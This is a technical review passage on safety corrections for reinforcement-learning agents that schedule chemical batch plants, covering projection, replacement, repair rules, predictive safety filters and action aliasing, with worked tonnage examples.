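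Suppose the agent proposes 40 tonnes for each task, with the same 25 tonnes of stock. Running only task 1 at 25 tonnes and running only task 2 at 25 tonnes are equally close to the proposal, so the projection has two answers. If the proposal for either task rises to 40.1 tonnes, only that task runs. A change of 0.1 tonnes can therefore move a 25-tonne batch from one reactor to the other. This is awkward for learning methods that rely on small adjustments and for methods that differentiate through the projection during training.

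The time a projection takes is unlikely to matter for a plant that makes one decision an hour, because the problem covers only one period of the schedule. Three tasks have only 8 on/off patterns, and each leaves a small quadratic programme. A solver can usually rule out most patterns without solving their programmes.

Training is more demanding because the simulator corrects an action in every simulated period. In the RTN plant of Ramanujam and colleagues, one training epoch has 128 episodes of 30 periods, or 3,840 corrections. If each were a projection taking 10 milliseconds (an assumed figure), the projections would take over an hour in 100 epochs. With clipping, complete training runs took between 7 and 21 minutes, depending on the algorithm. Projection would probably be practical for a plant of this size, but it could easily become the slowest part of training.

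### Replacing the action with a safe one

Replacement first checks whether the proposed action is safe. If it is, the plant executes it unchanged; if not, the plant executes another safe action. This substitute need not resemble the proposal, so replacement avoids the search for the closest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues found that the substitute commonly comes from either a fallback controller written in advance or a random draw from the set of safe actions. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

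A natural fallback for the two tasks is to leave both reactors idle, since an idle reactor uses no stock. The executed batches are then 0 and 0, the summed absolute gap is 80 tonnes and all 60 tonnes stay in the tank. A proposal totalling 60.1 tonnes would stop both reactors, even though one totalling 60 would run in full. The advantage of a fallback is that the designer needs only a check and one action known to be safe. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it is the only feasible option when the safe set takes too long to construct in real time. But idling can be unsafe in some states. If a running reaction is about to deliver into a nearly full tank, stopping the step that empties the tank causes an overflow.

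Random replacement needs more care in a batch plant than its usual description suggests. With two free reactors and enough stock, the safe actions that leave at least one reactor idle form only a point and two line segments. These have no area, so a uniform draw would almost always start both reactors. To avoid this, the designer must first draw which tasks to run and then draw their sizes.

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking using five learning algorithms on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. Masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses. For continuous actions, their version rescales the agent's whole output range to fit a box of safe actions. All three methods kept the system safe during and after training, and replacement performed best on average. Penalising the agent whenever the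 safety check intervened improved performance further.

This is a good reason to try replacement before building a projection, but it is weak evidence about batch plants. Neither control task has a minimum batch size or two reactors competing for material. Falling back for one step also does little harm in pendulum control, whereas an unnecessary idle period can delay a whole chain of batches. Their literature review covers 47 studies, mostly on vehicles, robots, power systems and standard control problems, and none on scheduling a chemical plant. In power systems, perhaps the nearest field, four of the six studies use projection, and only Ceusters et al. (2023), who work on multi-energy management, use replacement.

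### Repair rules in blending, maintenance and power

The suite of Ramanujam and colleagues mixes these approaches, except in its two batch plants. For most corrections, the simulator applies a short list of repairs one after another. This is fast, but one repair can undo another or break a different limit.

The blending problem is the only one that offers a choice of correction. The agent buys raw streams, sends them through blenders and sells the products. The setting "prop" scales or clips flows that would break a limit, "disable" sets them to zero, and "none" leaves them unchanged. If a source tank has 60 tonnes above its minimum and the agent proposes flows of 50 and 30 tonnes to two blenders, "prop" sends 37.5 and 22.5 tonnes, as proportional scaling does above. "Disable" sends nothing. "None" sends all 80 tonnes, and the simulator then clips the tank's stock to its minimum, which again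 creates 20 tonnes of material. The penalty for breaking the stock limit is the same in all three cases, because the simulator calculates it from the uncorrected flows.

Another rule forbids a blender from receiving and sending material in the same period. When the agent proposes both, "prop" and "disable" both keep the inflow and cancel every outflow. The result can be much further from the proposed action than the closest allowed action is. For example, if the agent proposes an inflow of 1 tonne and an outflow of 40, the simulator cancels the 40 tonnes, although cancelling the 1 tonne would also have satisfied the rule.

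The repair can cause an overflow. For example, suppose a 100-tonne blender holds 90 tonnes and the agent proposes moving 30 tonnes in and 30 out. This breaks the rule but would leave the level at 90. The simulator cancels the outflow, so the level rises to 120. No later step reduces the inflow, so the simulator clips the level to 100 and penalizes the agent for the excess. Cancelling the inflow instead would have left 60 tonnes in the blender, within its level limits.

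This rule may also explain some of the poor results on the blending problem. The simulator maps a network output of −1 to zero flow and any higher output to a positive flow. Unless the outputs are at the very bottom of their range, the agent proposes inflow and outflow together and loses the outflow, including any product being sent for sale. Six of the eight algorithms ended with average rewards between 0 and 0.04, as would be expected if the plant sold almost nothing.

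All those evaluation results come from the "prop" setting. An appendix plots training curves for the different settings, but the text does not discuss them or conclude which setting works best.

#### Forced maintenance

In the maintenance problem, the agent runs three compressors and decides each day which of them to service. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each service decision, and the simulator rounds it to yes or no. Four repairs follow:

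- If a service is overdue and the agent has not scheduled it, the simulator forces the service and stops production.
- If the agent schedules service and production together, the simulator stops production.
- If the last service was too recent and none is in progress, the simulator cancels the new one.
- If a service is in progress, the simulator continues it and stops production.

The forced services are a form of replacement, since the state of the compressor determines the executed action and the proposal has no influence.

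The order of the corrections matters here too. Suppose the agent proposes to service a recently serviced compressor and also to run it at 80% of capacity. If the simulator applies the rules in the printed order, it stops production because of the service, then cancels the service for being too early, which leaves the compressor idle for the day. If it cancelled the service first, the compressor could run at 80%.

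The simulator calculates its safety costs before making these repairs. That makes sense for an overdue service, because the cost penalizes the agent for missing it. The result is odd for demand, because the cost depends on the production the agent proposed. If a forced service stops a compressor that the agent wanted to run at full capacity, that day's cost omits the resulting shortage.

In a version with random failures, the simulator draws each compressor's failure time at the start of each episode. The failure falls on the nominal day, one day earlier or two days earlier, with equal probability. A correction that forces service according to the drawn day uses information that no plant operator would have, while one that follows the nominal day comes too late in two cases out of three.

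#### Generators

In the power problem, the agent decides every hour which generators to run and how much each should produce. Once a generator is switched on or off, it must stay that way for a minimum time. The simulator first repairs on/off decisions that break this rule. It then limits how far each generator's output can rise or fall within an hour, and finally multiplies the output by the repaired on/off decision, so that a generator that is off produces nothing.

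The last multiplication can undo the limit on falling output. Suppose a generator produces 80 megawatts and may drop by at most 30 in the hour it shuts down. Its minimum running time has passed, and the agent proposes to switch it off. The middle step raises the output to 50 megawatts, the lowest the limit allows, but the last step multiplies this by zero. The output therefore falls by 80 megawatts, 50 more than the limit. A projection that treated the on/off decision and the output together would keep the generator running at a lower output, because a generator at 80 megawatts cannot be off an hour later without breaking the limit.

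The repairs treat each generator separately, so a correction that lowers one generator's output does not raise another's to compensate. They do not require total output to meet demand, but the reward penalizes any shortage.

#### Can the air-separation plant switch off?

In the air-separation plant, which makes liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon, the agent chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each of several extreme operating points from the plant's history, instead of choosing production rates directly. The simulator divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, then mixes the operating points in those proportions. For example, with three operating points and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the plant runs a mixture of 25%, 25% and 50%. Every mixture lies within the range of past operation, so no production rate needs further correction.

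Rescaling discards the overall size of the weights. Weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 give the same mixture as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so lowering every weight by the same factor does not reduce the plant's output. Rescaling also differs from projection, which picks the closest nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Rescaling changes weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while projection changes them to 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

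According to the description, the plant has an "Off" mode with zero output, and switching is instantaneous and free. Taken literally, however, the formulas leave no way to reach this free mode. The production cost is zero only when the weights add up to zero, but after rescaling they always add up to 1. If the agent outputs only zeros, the rescaling divides by zero. The plant could still produce nothing if one of the historical operating points had zero output, but it would incur the fixed hourly cost of running.

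Even if the code treats all-zero weights as a special case, "Off" would be a single point in the agent's output range, and any positive weight, however small, would return the plant to a full mixture. A separate on/off output would be easier to learn. The missing "Off" mode may have contributed to the overfilled tanks that Ramanujam and colleagues report for this plant, but it cannot fully explain them. Later in training, some agents produced too little on some days, so some operating points must have had low output.

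### Rounding to a permitted task

Mowbray and colleagues correct a different kind of decision. Their agent chooses only which customer order each of four processing units works on, because all batch sizes are fixed in advance. Its network outputs one continuous number per unit, and the simulator rounds it to the index of a permitted order. A busy unit must continue its current order, while a free unit may take any unfinished order that it can process and that is allowed to follow its previous one.

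In the larger of Mowbray and colleagues' two test problems, unit 2 can process orders 4, 5, 6, 10, 14 and 15, but after order 4 it may continue only with 5, 10, 14 or 15. If the network's output corresponds to 7.2, the nearest permitted number is 5. This is effectively a one-dimensional projection for each unit, but the distances have no physical meaning because the order numbers are only labels. Renumbering the orders would change which one the unit receives. They acknowledge that numerically close decisions need not have similar effects on the plant.

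Like the separate stock checks, the rounding treats each unit on its own, and it leaves a similar gap. Orders 5 and 15 can each run on unit 2 or unit 4, so both units may round to the same order at the same time, which the plant does not allow. Mowbray and colleagues decided against a logical rule for this case because it would considerably bias the agent's choices. Serving the units in a fixed order, for instance, would always favour the same unit. They use a penalty instead:

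$$\phi = R - 250\,\left\|[g]^+\right\|_2, \qquad g_i = (\text{number of units working on order } i) - 1.$$

Here $[g]^+$ is $g$ with negative entries set to zero. One duplicated order adds a penalty of 250 in each period it occurs, and two add about 354. A complete schedule for the smaller problem scores between about −62 and −75, so the penalty for a single duplication outweighs any possible gain from a faster schedule.

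The rounding makes the reward jump as the network's parameters change, so Mowbray and colleagues train without gradients. They improve a population of 60 candidate networks over 150 rounds, using a random search that combines particle swarm optimisation and simulated annealing. Where the plant is uncertain, they test each candidate on 50 simulated schedules per round, or 450,000 simulations in total. Training took one to two hours.

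The experiments used 8 orders and then 15, with and without random processing times, random due dates and delayed availability of orders and units. The baseline was an optimisation solver that used expected values for the uncertain quantities and updated its schedule as the plant changed. With 8 orders and no uncertainty, the agent matched the solver. Under uncertainty, it did better in four of six conditions, at best scoring −67.4 against the solver's −71.6. With 15 orders, it was 1.75% worse on average. Once trained, the agent made each decision 150 times faster than the solver in the small problem and 500 times faster in the large one.

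The limit that depended on the penalty held less reliably than those built into the rounding. With 8 orders, the agents trained for the best average result broke it in about one of 500 test simulations in one condition, and never in the others. With 15 orders, a conservative estimate of the probability that a schedule had no violations fell as low as 0.95. Mowbray and colleagues attribute the violations to random events that did not occur in the 50 training simulations per candidate, and they suggest using more simulations. The agent was also sensitive to errors in the model. When they shifted the range of processing times in the 8-order problem by one day from the range used in training, the same estimate fell to about 0.8.

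Later work has kept the list of permitted tasks but not always the rounding. For instance, Johnn and colleagues' agent picks directly from such a list, so the task numbering does not determine which task it gets.

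## Does correcting each action keep the plant within its limits over time?

A correction that checks only the present state can allow a batch that breaks a limit later. Full tanks are the main problem, because a batch takes its inputs at once but delivers its output only when it finishes. In Ramanujam and colleagues' batch plants, the correction checks whether the inputs and equipment are available, but not whether there will be room for the output.

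### Ten tonnes that disappear

Suppose a tank may hold at most 100 tonnes and now holds 90. A reactor delivers a 20-tonne batch that it started two periods ago, and no task draws from the tank. The level should rise to 110 tonnes, but the simulator records one violation, sets the level to 100 and continues, so 10 tonnes disappear.

When the reactor started, it was free and had enough input, so the correction left the proposal unchanged. The correction gap was zero, so the agent received no sanitisation penalty. By the time the violation appears, the batch is finished and a correction can no longer reduce the batch size.

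An operator can follow an instruction to cut a batch from 80 to 50 tonnes, but not one to cut a tank level from 110 to 100 tonnes, because the level results from earlier decisions. Ramanujam and colleagues call changing the level this way "state sanitization" in their air-separation plant and say it prevents storage violations, but it does so only in the simulator's records. In a real plant, the extra 10 tonnes would spill, go to another vessel, or stay in the reactor and block its next batch, whereas the simulated reactor is free again at once.

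The same thing happens at the lower limit. When two batches together overdraw a tank, as in the earlier example with two tasks, the simulator raises the stock to its minimum, which supplies material that nobody bought or made. This error can be profitable because the plant can turn the extra material into product and sell it. The revenue goes into the reward, while the violation adds only 1 to the cost.

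Scheduling models can include real actions that serve the same purpose. McAllister, Rawlings and Maravelias (2022), in *The inherent robustness of closed-loop scheduling*, let the scheduler hold a finished batch in its vessel for another period, repeatedly if necessary. They argue that any scheduling algorithm often needs this or a similar option to keep stocks of intermediates within their maximum when delays occur or demand changes. Gupta and Maravelias (2017), in *A General State-Space Formulation for Online Scheduling*, use a dummy task to store a drug ingredient in the bioreactor that made it. In the tank example, holding the batch would keep the level at 90 tonnes, but the reactor could not start another batch.

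McAllister and colleagues also allow finished products to be disposed of, up to a fixed amount per period and at a high cost. This disposal could represent a move to long-term storage rather than waste. Clipping an overfull tank is like allowing any quantity of any material to be disposed of, penalized as one violation.

### Counting what is already on its way

The overflow was avoidable when the batch started. If the tank already held 90 tonnes and no other delivery was due, there was room for 10 tonnes of output, not 20. A correction can enforce this by subtracting the queue of pending deliveries as well as the present stock:

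$$\nu_{i,r}\, b_{i,t} \;\le\; X_r^{\max} - X_{r,t} - \sum_k p_{r,k}.$$

The left side is the amount of material $r$ that the new batch will deliver, and the sum covers everything in the queue. If a second reactor is due to deliver 6 tonnes to the same tank, the limit for the new batch falls from 10 tonnes to 4. If the minimum batch size is 5 tonnes, the correction has to cancel the new batch. When several tasks that feed one tank start together, their combined deliveries have to fit in the remaining room.

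This rule protects the tank permanently because it keeps the plant inside a *control-invariant set*. *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023) gives the standard definition: a set of states $R$ is control-invariant if, from every state in $R$, at least one allowed action leads to a next state also in $R$. For the tank, $R$ contains the states in which stock plus pending deliveries is at most 100 tonnes. If the plant starts no new batch, material only moves from the queue into the tank, so the total cannot grow. Idling therefore always keeps the plant in $R$. The tank level can never exceed the total, so it also stays at or below 100 tonnes.

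A tank with 90 tonnes in stock and 20 on the way is outside this set. An overflow may still be avoidable if another task can draw off 10 tonnes in time. If that task's reactor is out of order and the finished batch cannot wait in its vessel, no action can prevent the overflow. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls such states no-win scenarios and defines a *safety filter* as a process that monitors proposed actions and changes them when necessary to keep the system out of such states.

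Projection also needs this stricter standard, because projecting onto the actions that are feasible now does not ensure that the plant can stay within its limits later. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, count an action as safe only if some policy can respect every limit from the next step onwards. They also assume that the set of safe actions is convex, which they consider mild because engineers commonly use convex approximations inside the true set. The assumption is more restrictive in a batch plant with minimum batch sizes, where the feasible set consists of disconnected pieces. A convex approximation has to fit inside one piece, so it would determine in advance which reactors run.

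Bo and colleagues applied a known control-invariant set to a simulated chemical reactor. During training, they rewarded the agent for staying in the set. Whenever an action led out of it, they returned the simulator to its previous state so the agent could try again. A real plant cannot be reset this way, nor can its stocks be clipped to their limits. But the reset discards the failed step, whereas clipping a stock continues the schedule with the wrong amount of material.

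In operation, a supervisor program predicts the next state before the reactor executes the action. If that state is outside the set, the agent immediately retrains for a limited number of updates. If the agent still proposes an unsafe action, the supervisor uses a safe one from a backup table. Bo and colleagues assumed an exact model, and a follow-up, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), adds robustness to the approach.

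The queue rule is safe but can be wasteful, because it counts every delivery and no future withdrawals. Even a plant that stays idle forever satisfies it. Bo and colleagues argue that safety filters in general address only safety and may sacrifice performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* partly answers this objection by proving that a sufficiently permissive filter preserves the best long-run performance. The queue rule may not be permissive enough, since it forbids every batch whose output would fit only after another task has drawn material from the tank.

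### Looking for a feasible continuation

Robots face a similar problem. In *SAFTER* (2026), a command can respect every clearance at the present moment and still leave the robot too little distance to stop. One solution is to look for a safe continuation before accepting an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a *predictive safety filter*. In each period, it solves

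$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-a\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal{X},\;\; u_i\in\mathcal{U},\;\; x_N\in\mathcal{S}.$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $x_0$ is the present state and $f$ is a model of the plant. The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the states and actions within limits, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains states from which a known controller can keep the plant safe. The filter plans $N$ periods ahead but executes only the first action, $u_0$. If a safe plan can start with $a$, the plant runs $a$ unchanged. Otherwise, it runs the closest action to $a$ that can start a safe plan.

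In the two-reactor plant from the beginning, the tank for intermediate B has a capacity of 12 tonnes and holds 8 at hour 2. The agent proposes a 10-tonne reaction and no finishing batch. The queue rule would cut the reaction to 4 tonnes, but a predictive filter accepts all 10 because the finishing reactor can still draw off 6 tonnes at hour 3, before the reaction's output arrives.

At hour 3, the agent again proposes no finishing batch. Accepting that choice would make an overflow unavoidable, so the filter starts a 6-tonne finishing batch. The reaction then fills the tank to exactly 12 tonnes. The correction in Ramanujam and colleagues' batch plants could not have started this batch, because it can reduce or cancel a batch the agent proposes but cannot add one.

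A filter that corrects only the next action can intervene late and make large changes. According to *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), such filters can be short-sighted, overly cautious or oscillatory. A multi-step filter simulates the agent's actions over the whole horizon, then corrects them all together. In the two-reactor plant, it could start one 3-tonne finishing batch at hour 2 and another at hour 3, instead of a single 6-tonne batch at hour 3.

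When the filter finds no plan of full length, Wabersich and Zeilinger shorten the horizon by one period. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan is still feasible, so a solution always exists. Once the horizon has shrunk to zero, the plant is in $\mathcal{S}$ and the known controller takes over.

In a batch plant, one option for $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states allowed by the queue rule, with idling as the controller. *A State-Space Model and Advanced Control Methods for Chemical Production Scheduling* describes two others, a periodic schedule that the plant can repeat indefinitely and a "safety state" that restricts both the stocks and the tasks in progress.

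The search is also much larger than a projection over one period. Three tasks over ten periods have more than a billion on/off patterns, although a solver can rule out most of them. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that finding a safe policy is generally easier than finding the best one. This is also true for batch plants, because the filter can accept any feasible plan that begins with the agent's proposal. But the plan must satisfy the same stock and equipment constraints as one from a scheduling solver, so the filter reduces the trained agent's speed advantage.

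### When the plant departs from the model

To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. With limits scaled to 1, the margin after $i$ steps is

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the system is slower to recover from a deviation. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, the margin is 2% after one step and about 38% after twenty. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. The same learning method without the filter did break them.

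They also prove that, for every margin, the filter keeps the system within limits at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and a safe plan exists at the start. Engineers still have to find out how small the error must be, for instance by simulation. Larger errors can make the filter fail, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the assumptions can do the same. They add a recovery step that solves a problem with softened limits, which always has a solution, and steers the system back to where the filter works.

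In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to learn the filter itself, without an explicit model. They keep the filter in the form of a quadratic programme so that they can formally certify its safety. In their numerical tests, it outperformed both a model-based filter and an ordinary neural network. However, a quadratic programme has no on/off variables, so it cannot represent minimum batch sizes.

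The 2018 proof fits batch plants poorly because it assumes that small control adjustments can make up for small deviations. For example, if a finishing reactor has a 3-tonne minimum and was going to stay idle, it cannot draw off 1 extra tonne. Breakdowns also fit the proof poorly because they are large deviations. McAllister and Rawlings (2022), in *Inherent Stochastic Robustness of Model Predictive Control to Large and Infrequent Disturbances*, treat breakdowns as a separate class and define robustness to them in terms of probability.

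#### Uncertain yields

A tank can overflow when a batch yields more than expected. If the tank has room for 10 tonnes and yields can be 5% above the estimate, the correction would have to limit the expected output to about 9.5 tonnes. A plan that relies on this output to feed another task has to assume the lowest plausible yield instead. Gupta and Maravelias build conservative yields and processing times into their model, but no single value is conservative for every limit.

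#### Late deliveries

A late delivery can overfill a tank if the plan relies on withdrawals, but not under the queue rule, which still counts the late batch as pending. Suppose an empty 100-tonne tank is due to receive 60 tonnes at hour 1 and 60 more at hour 3, and the plan is to draw off the first 60 at hour 2. If the first delivery is two hours late, there is nothing to draw off at hour 2, and 120 tonnes arrive together at hour 3. The queue rule would have limited the second batch to 40 tonnes.

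#### Breakdowns

In the two-reactor plant, the predictive filter accepted the 10-tonne reaction because the finishing reactor could make room for its output in the tank. If the finishing reactor breaks down at hour 3, the fallback plan also fails because it uses that reactor. The tank then overflows by 6 tonnes unless reactor 1 can hold its batch. The output of the 4-tonne reaction that the queue rule allows would have fitted. The choice between the two methods depends on how much production the plant would give up for protection against a breakdown.

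*Robust Recursive Feasibility for Closed-Loop (Online) Scheduling* widens the set of states in which a plan may end, so that a feasible plan still exists after a disturbance. This matters most for plans with short horizons and plants running near maximum capacity.

Spare capacity also determines whether a plant can complete its orders after a breakdown. For a plant that makes steel and methanol, *A Process-Aware Demand Response Evaluation Framework for Hydrogen-Integrated Zero-Carbon Steel Plants* (2026) requires every short-term plan to include at least a proportional share of the remaining order. With 120 tonnes to make in 12 periods, for example, a four-period plan must include at least 40 tonnes. If the plant can make at most 10 tonnes per period, it can complete the order only if it loses no time. After a breakdown lasting one period, it could make only 110 tonnes in the remaining 11,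 enough to complete an order of 110 tonnes but not one of 120.

#### Faulty stock readings

If a gauge shows 87 tonnes when the tank holds 90, the queue rule allows 13 tonnes of new output and the tank ends up at 103. A gauge that reads too high can cause the tank to fall below its lower limit. If a tank that must keep 5 tonnes holds 27 but the gauge shows 30, the correction releases 25 tonnes and leaves 2. A 3-tonne margin would solve both problems if the error never exceeded 3 tonnes, but the error of a drifting gauge will eventually exceed any fixed margin. Lecture slides on predictive control from syscop (2025), a control-engineering group in Freiburg, treat measurement errors separately from disturbances to the process. Feedback has to tolerate small errors of both kinds, but every control system fails if a disturbance is large enough.

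In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) test trained policies against such problems before a plant uses them. They simulated a paper machine with sensor noise, delays and drift, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark, with noise, sticking valves and its 21 built-in disturbances. Their method approves a policy, rejects it, or abstains and leaves the plant to a conventional controller. It approved or rejected 88.6% of policies. Of those it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

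Scenario tests provide useful evidence about a whole policy, but they do not guarantee that it will stay within a hard limit. A policy counts as safe if it fails at most 5% of the test scenarios. It can violate limits even in a scenario it passes, because the score combines the frequency of violations with tail risk and recovery time.

### Compressors that may fail early

The random version of Ramanujam and colleagues' maintenance problem includes one of these uncertainties, because each compressor's limit is equally likely to fall on the nominal day, one day before it, or two days before it. The nominal figure is called the mean time to failure, but the actual mean in this version is one day less than that figure. If the draws are independent, all three compressors last until their nominal day in one episode in 27.

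The agent observes the number of days since each compressor's last service, but not the limit the simulator drew. A correction that a real plant could use would force a service two days before the nominal limit. With a nominal limit of 20 days (an invented figure), each compressor would run for 18 days between services. This gives up at most two days per cycle and prevents every failure the simulator can produce. It works because the uncertainty in the simulator's limit has a known bound. Real compressors have no guaranteed minimum life, so engineers would have to estimate a service age from failure data and accept some risk.

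The simulator also makes failures milder than they would be in practice. When a compressor reaches its limit without a service, the simulator applies a penalty and forces a service of the usual length, but it doesn't model any damage or a longer repair. As with the overfull tank, the simulated plant continues from a better state than a real one would.

Even if the service age is correct, a rule that treats each compressor separately will take two out of service at once if they reach that age on the same day. The plant has no product storage, so it has to buy the missing gas or fall short of demand. Servicing one compressor earlier could avoid this, but only a method that looks ahead would find that solution.

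### What can a one-step correction secure?

A correction that considers only the next action can secure some limits permanently, provided it uses the right information:

| Limit | Is a one-step correction enough? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Yes | The plant runs the batch size it receives |
| One task per unit | Yes | The correction checks tasks together and knows which units are busy or broken |
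| Minimum stock | Yes | The correction checks all withdrawals together, including shipments, and a margin covers errors in the readings |
| Maximum stock | Yes, if it counts pending deliveries | Pending deliveries include purchases, yields stay below the assumed maximum, and a margin covers errors in the readings |
| Service before failure | Yes, if it uses the earliest possible failure day | That day is known, and the plant can manage without several machines at once |
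| Orders on time | No | The plant needs a plan for the remaining periods and spare capacity for lost ones |

The correction Ramanujam and colleagues published for their batch plants checks each task separately and ignores pending deliveries. Batch size is the only limit in the table that it guarantees in all cases. It also prevents double-booking when every task has its own unit, and it keeps a tank above its minimum stock when only one task draws on it. Checking tasks jointly and adding the queue rule would guarantee both stock limits in the simulator, where yields and readings are exact, without a predictive filter. A filter is worth adding when the queue rule leaves reactors idle too often.

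## What does the agent learn when many proposals lead to the same executed action?

Correcting an action also changes the data the agent learns from. In the earlier example, the 30 tonnes of intermediate in the tank limit a batch to 50 tonnes. Proposals of 60 and 90 tonnes both run as 50, so they have the same expected return. Markgraf and colleagues call this overlap *action aliasing*. Unless the reward penalizes the difference between the proposed and executed batch sizes, the agent gets no signal to lower its proposal.

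If 50 tonnes is the best batch, aliasing does no harm in that state. But suppose 30 tonnes would be best, because another task will soon need the rest of the intermediate. An agent that proposes 45 tonnes does slightly better when it tries 44, and small adjustments lead it down to 30. An agent that proposes 90 tonnes gets the same result at 89, 70 and 51, so it has to lower its proposal by more than 40 tonnes before the result changes.

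High proposals can also cause problems in other states, because one network makes the proposals for all of them. If the tank later holds 60 tonnes, the inputs allow a batch of 110, so an agent whose proposals have drifted to 90 will run a batch of 90.

Random exploration can bring the agent back below the cap if its proposals are close to it. Suppose the agent draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. If the mean is 60, about one proposal in six falls below the cap of 50, but if the mean is 90, only about one in 30,000 does. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that clipping actions adds no bias, but that learning can become very slow once the policy is in the flat region. Its method widens exploration when the critic is flat, which makes a useful sample more likely.

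### Which proposals share a correction?

With several batches, aliasing affects only some changes to the proposal. For the two tasks that share 60 tonnes of stock, projection turns a proposal of 50 and 30 tonnes into 40 and 20. It does the same to 45 and 25, and to 60 and 40. Raising or lowering both proposed amounts equally doesn't change the executed batches as long as the proposed total still exceeds the stock. Moving a tonne from one proposed batch to the other does change them, for example to 41 and 19.

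The general result uses the *normal cone*. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the feasible set in the present state, assumed convex, and let $y$ be a point on its boundary. The normal cone at $y$ is

$$N(y)=\{\,n : n^\top(z-y)\le 0 \;\text{ for all } z\in\mathcal{F}\,\}.$$

In words, it contains the directions that lead straight out of the set at $y$, at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every direction that leads into it. Markgraf and colleagues' lemma is that every proposal $a=y+n$, with $n$ in this cone, has $y$ as its projection. To see why, compare the distance from $a$ to any other feasible point $z$:

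$$\|a-z\|^2=\|n\|^2+2\,n^\top(y-z)+\|y-z\|^2 .$$

The middle term is nonnegative by the definition of the cone, and the last term is positive unless $z=y$. So every other feasible point is farther from $a$ than $y$ is.

Along the stock limit in the example, the cone is a single ray on which both proposed batches increase equally. At a corner it is wider. When the executed batches are 60 and 0 tonnes, the stock limit and task 2's lower limit of zero both apply, and every proposal in which task 1 exceeds task 2 by at least 60 tonnes gives the same result. For example, proposals of 90 and 10, 90 and 25, and 100 and 5 tonnes all become 60 and 0, and small changes to these proposals don't alter the executed batches.

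### Correction inside the environment or inside the policy

Markgraf and colleagues analyse two ways of training an agent with a projection. In the first, the simulator corrects the agent's proposed action, and the learning algorithm treats the correction as part of the environment. In the second, the correction is the last layer of the policy, so the learning algorithm differentiates through it. The plant runs the same batches either way, but the algorithm calculates its updates differently.

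Consider a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta$, which proposes one definite action $a=\pi_\theta(s)$ in each state. Write $\Phi$ for the correction, so the plant executes $y=\Phi(s,a)$. With the correction inside the environment, the critic $Q^{\text{env}}(s,a)$ estimates the return that follows a *proposal*. The update improves the policy by following the critic's slope:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q^{\text{env}}(s,a)\right].$$

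The proposal affects the return only through the executed action. An exact critic therefore assigns the same value to all proposals that are corrected to the same action, and its slope is zero in the directions between them. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*. For the single capped batch, the slope is zero at every proposal above 50 tonnes, so the update is zero too.

With the correction inside the policy, the critic $Q^{\text{exec}}(s,y)$ estimates the return that follows an *executed* action. It has a meaningful slope at 50 tonnes. But the algorithm needs the derivative of the corrected policy, which by the chain rule has an extra factor:

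$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_y Q^{\text{exec}}(s,y)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the *Jacobian* of the projection, a matrix that describes how much each executed batch changes when each proposed batch changes slightly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) derives it by differentiating the projection's optimality conditions. When the limits are linear, a small change in the proposal must leave the executed action on every limit that holds it back (the active limits), so the executed action can move only along them. The projection therefore keeps the part of the change that runs along the active limits and removes the perpendicular part. If the columns of $N$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along all the active limits, then $M=NN^\top$.

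For the two tasks on the stock limit, the only such direction gives one task what it takes from the other:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one instead of two, so one of the two independent directions is lost. If task 1 again earns 1 unit of money per tonne and task 2 earns 3, the critic's slope is $(1,3)$, and multiplying by $M$ gives $(-1,1)$. The update correctly shifts stock from task 1 to task 2. Now suppose the intermediate is worth more later, so that both batches should shrink and the slope is $(-2,-1)$. Multiplying by $M$ gives $(-0.5,0.5)$. The update still shifts stock to task 2 but doesn't lower the total, so the plant keeps using all 60 tonnes. At a corner, $M$ is zero and the update vanishes, which is known as the *zero-gradient problem*.

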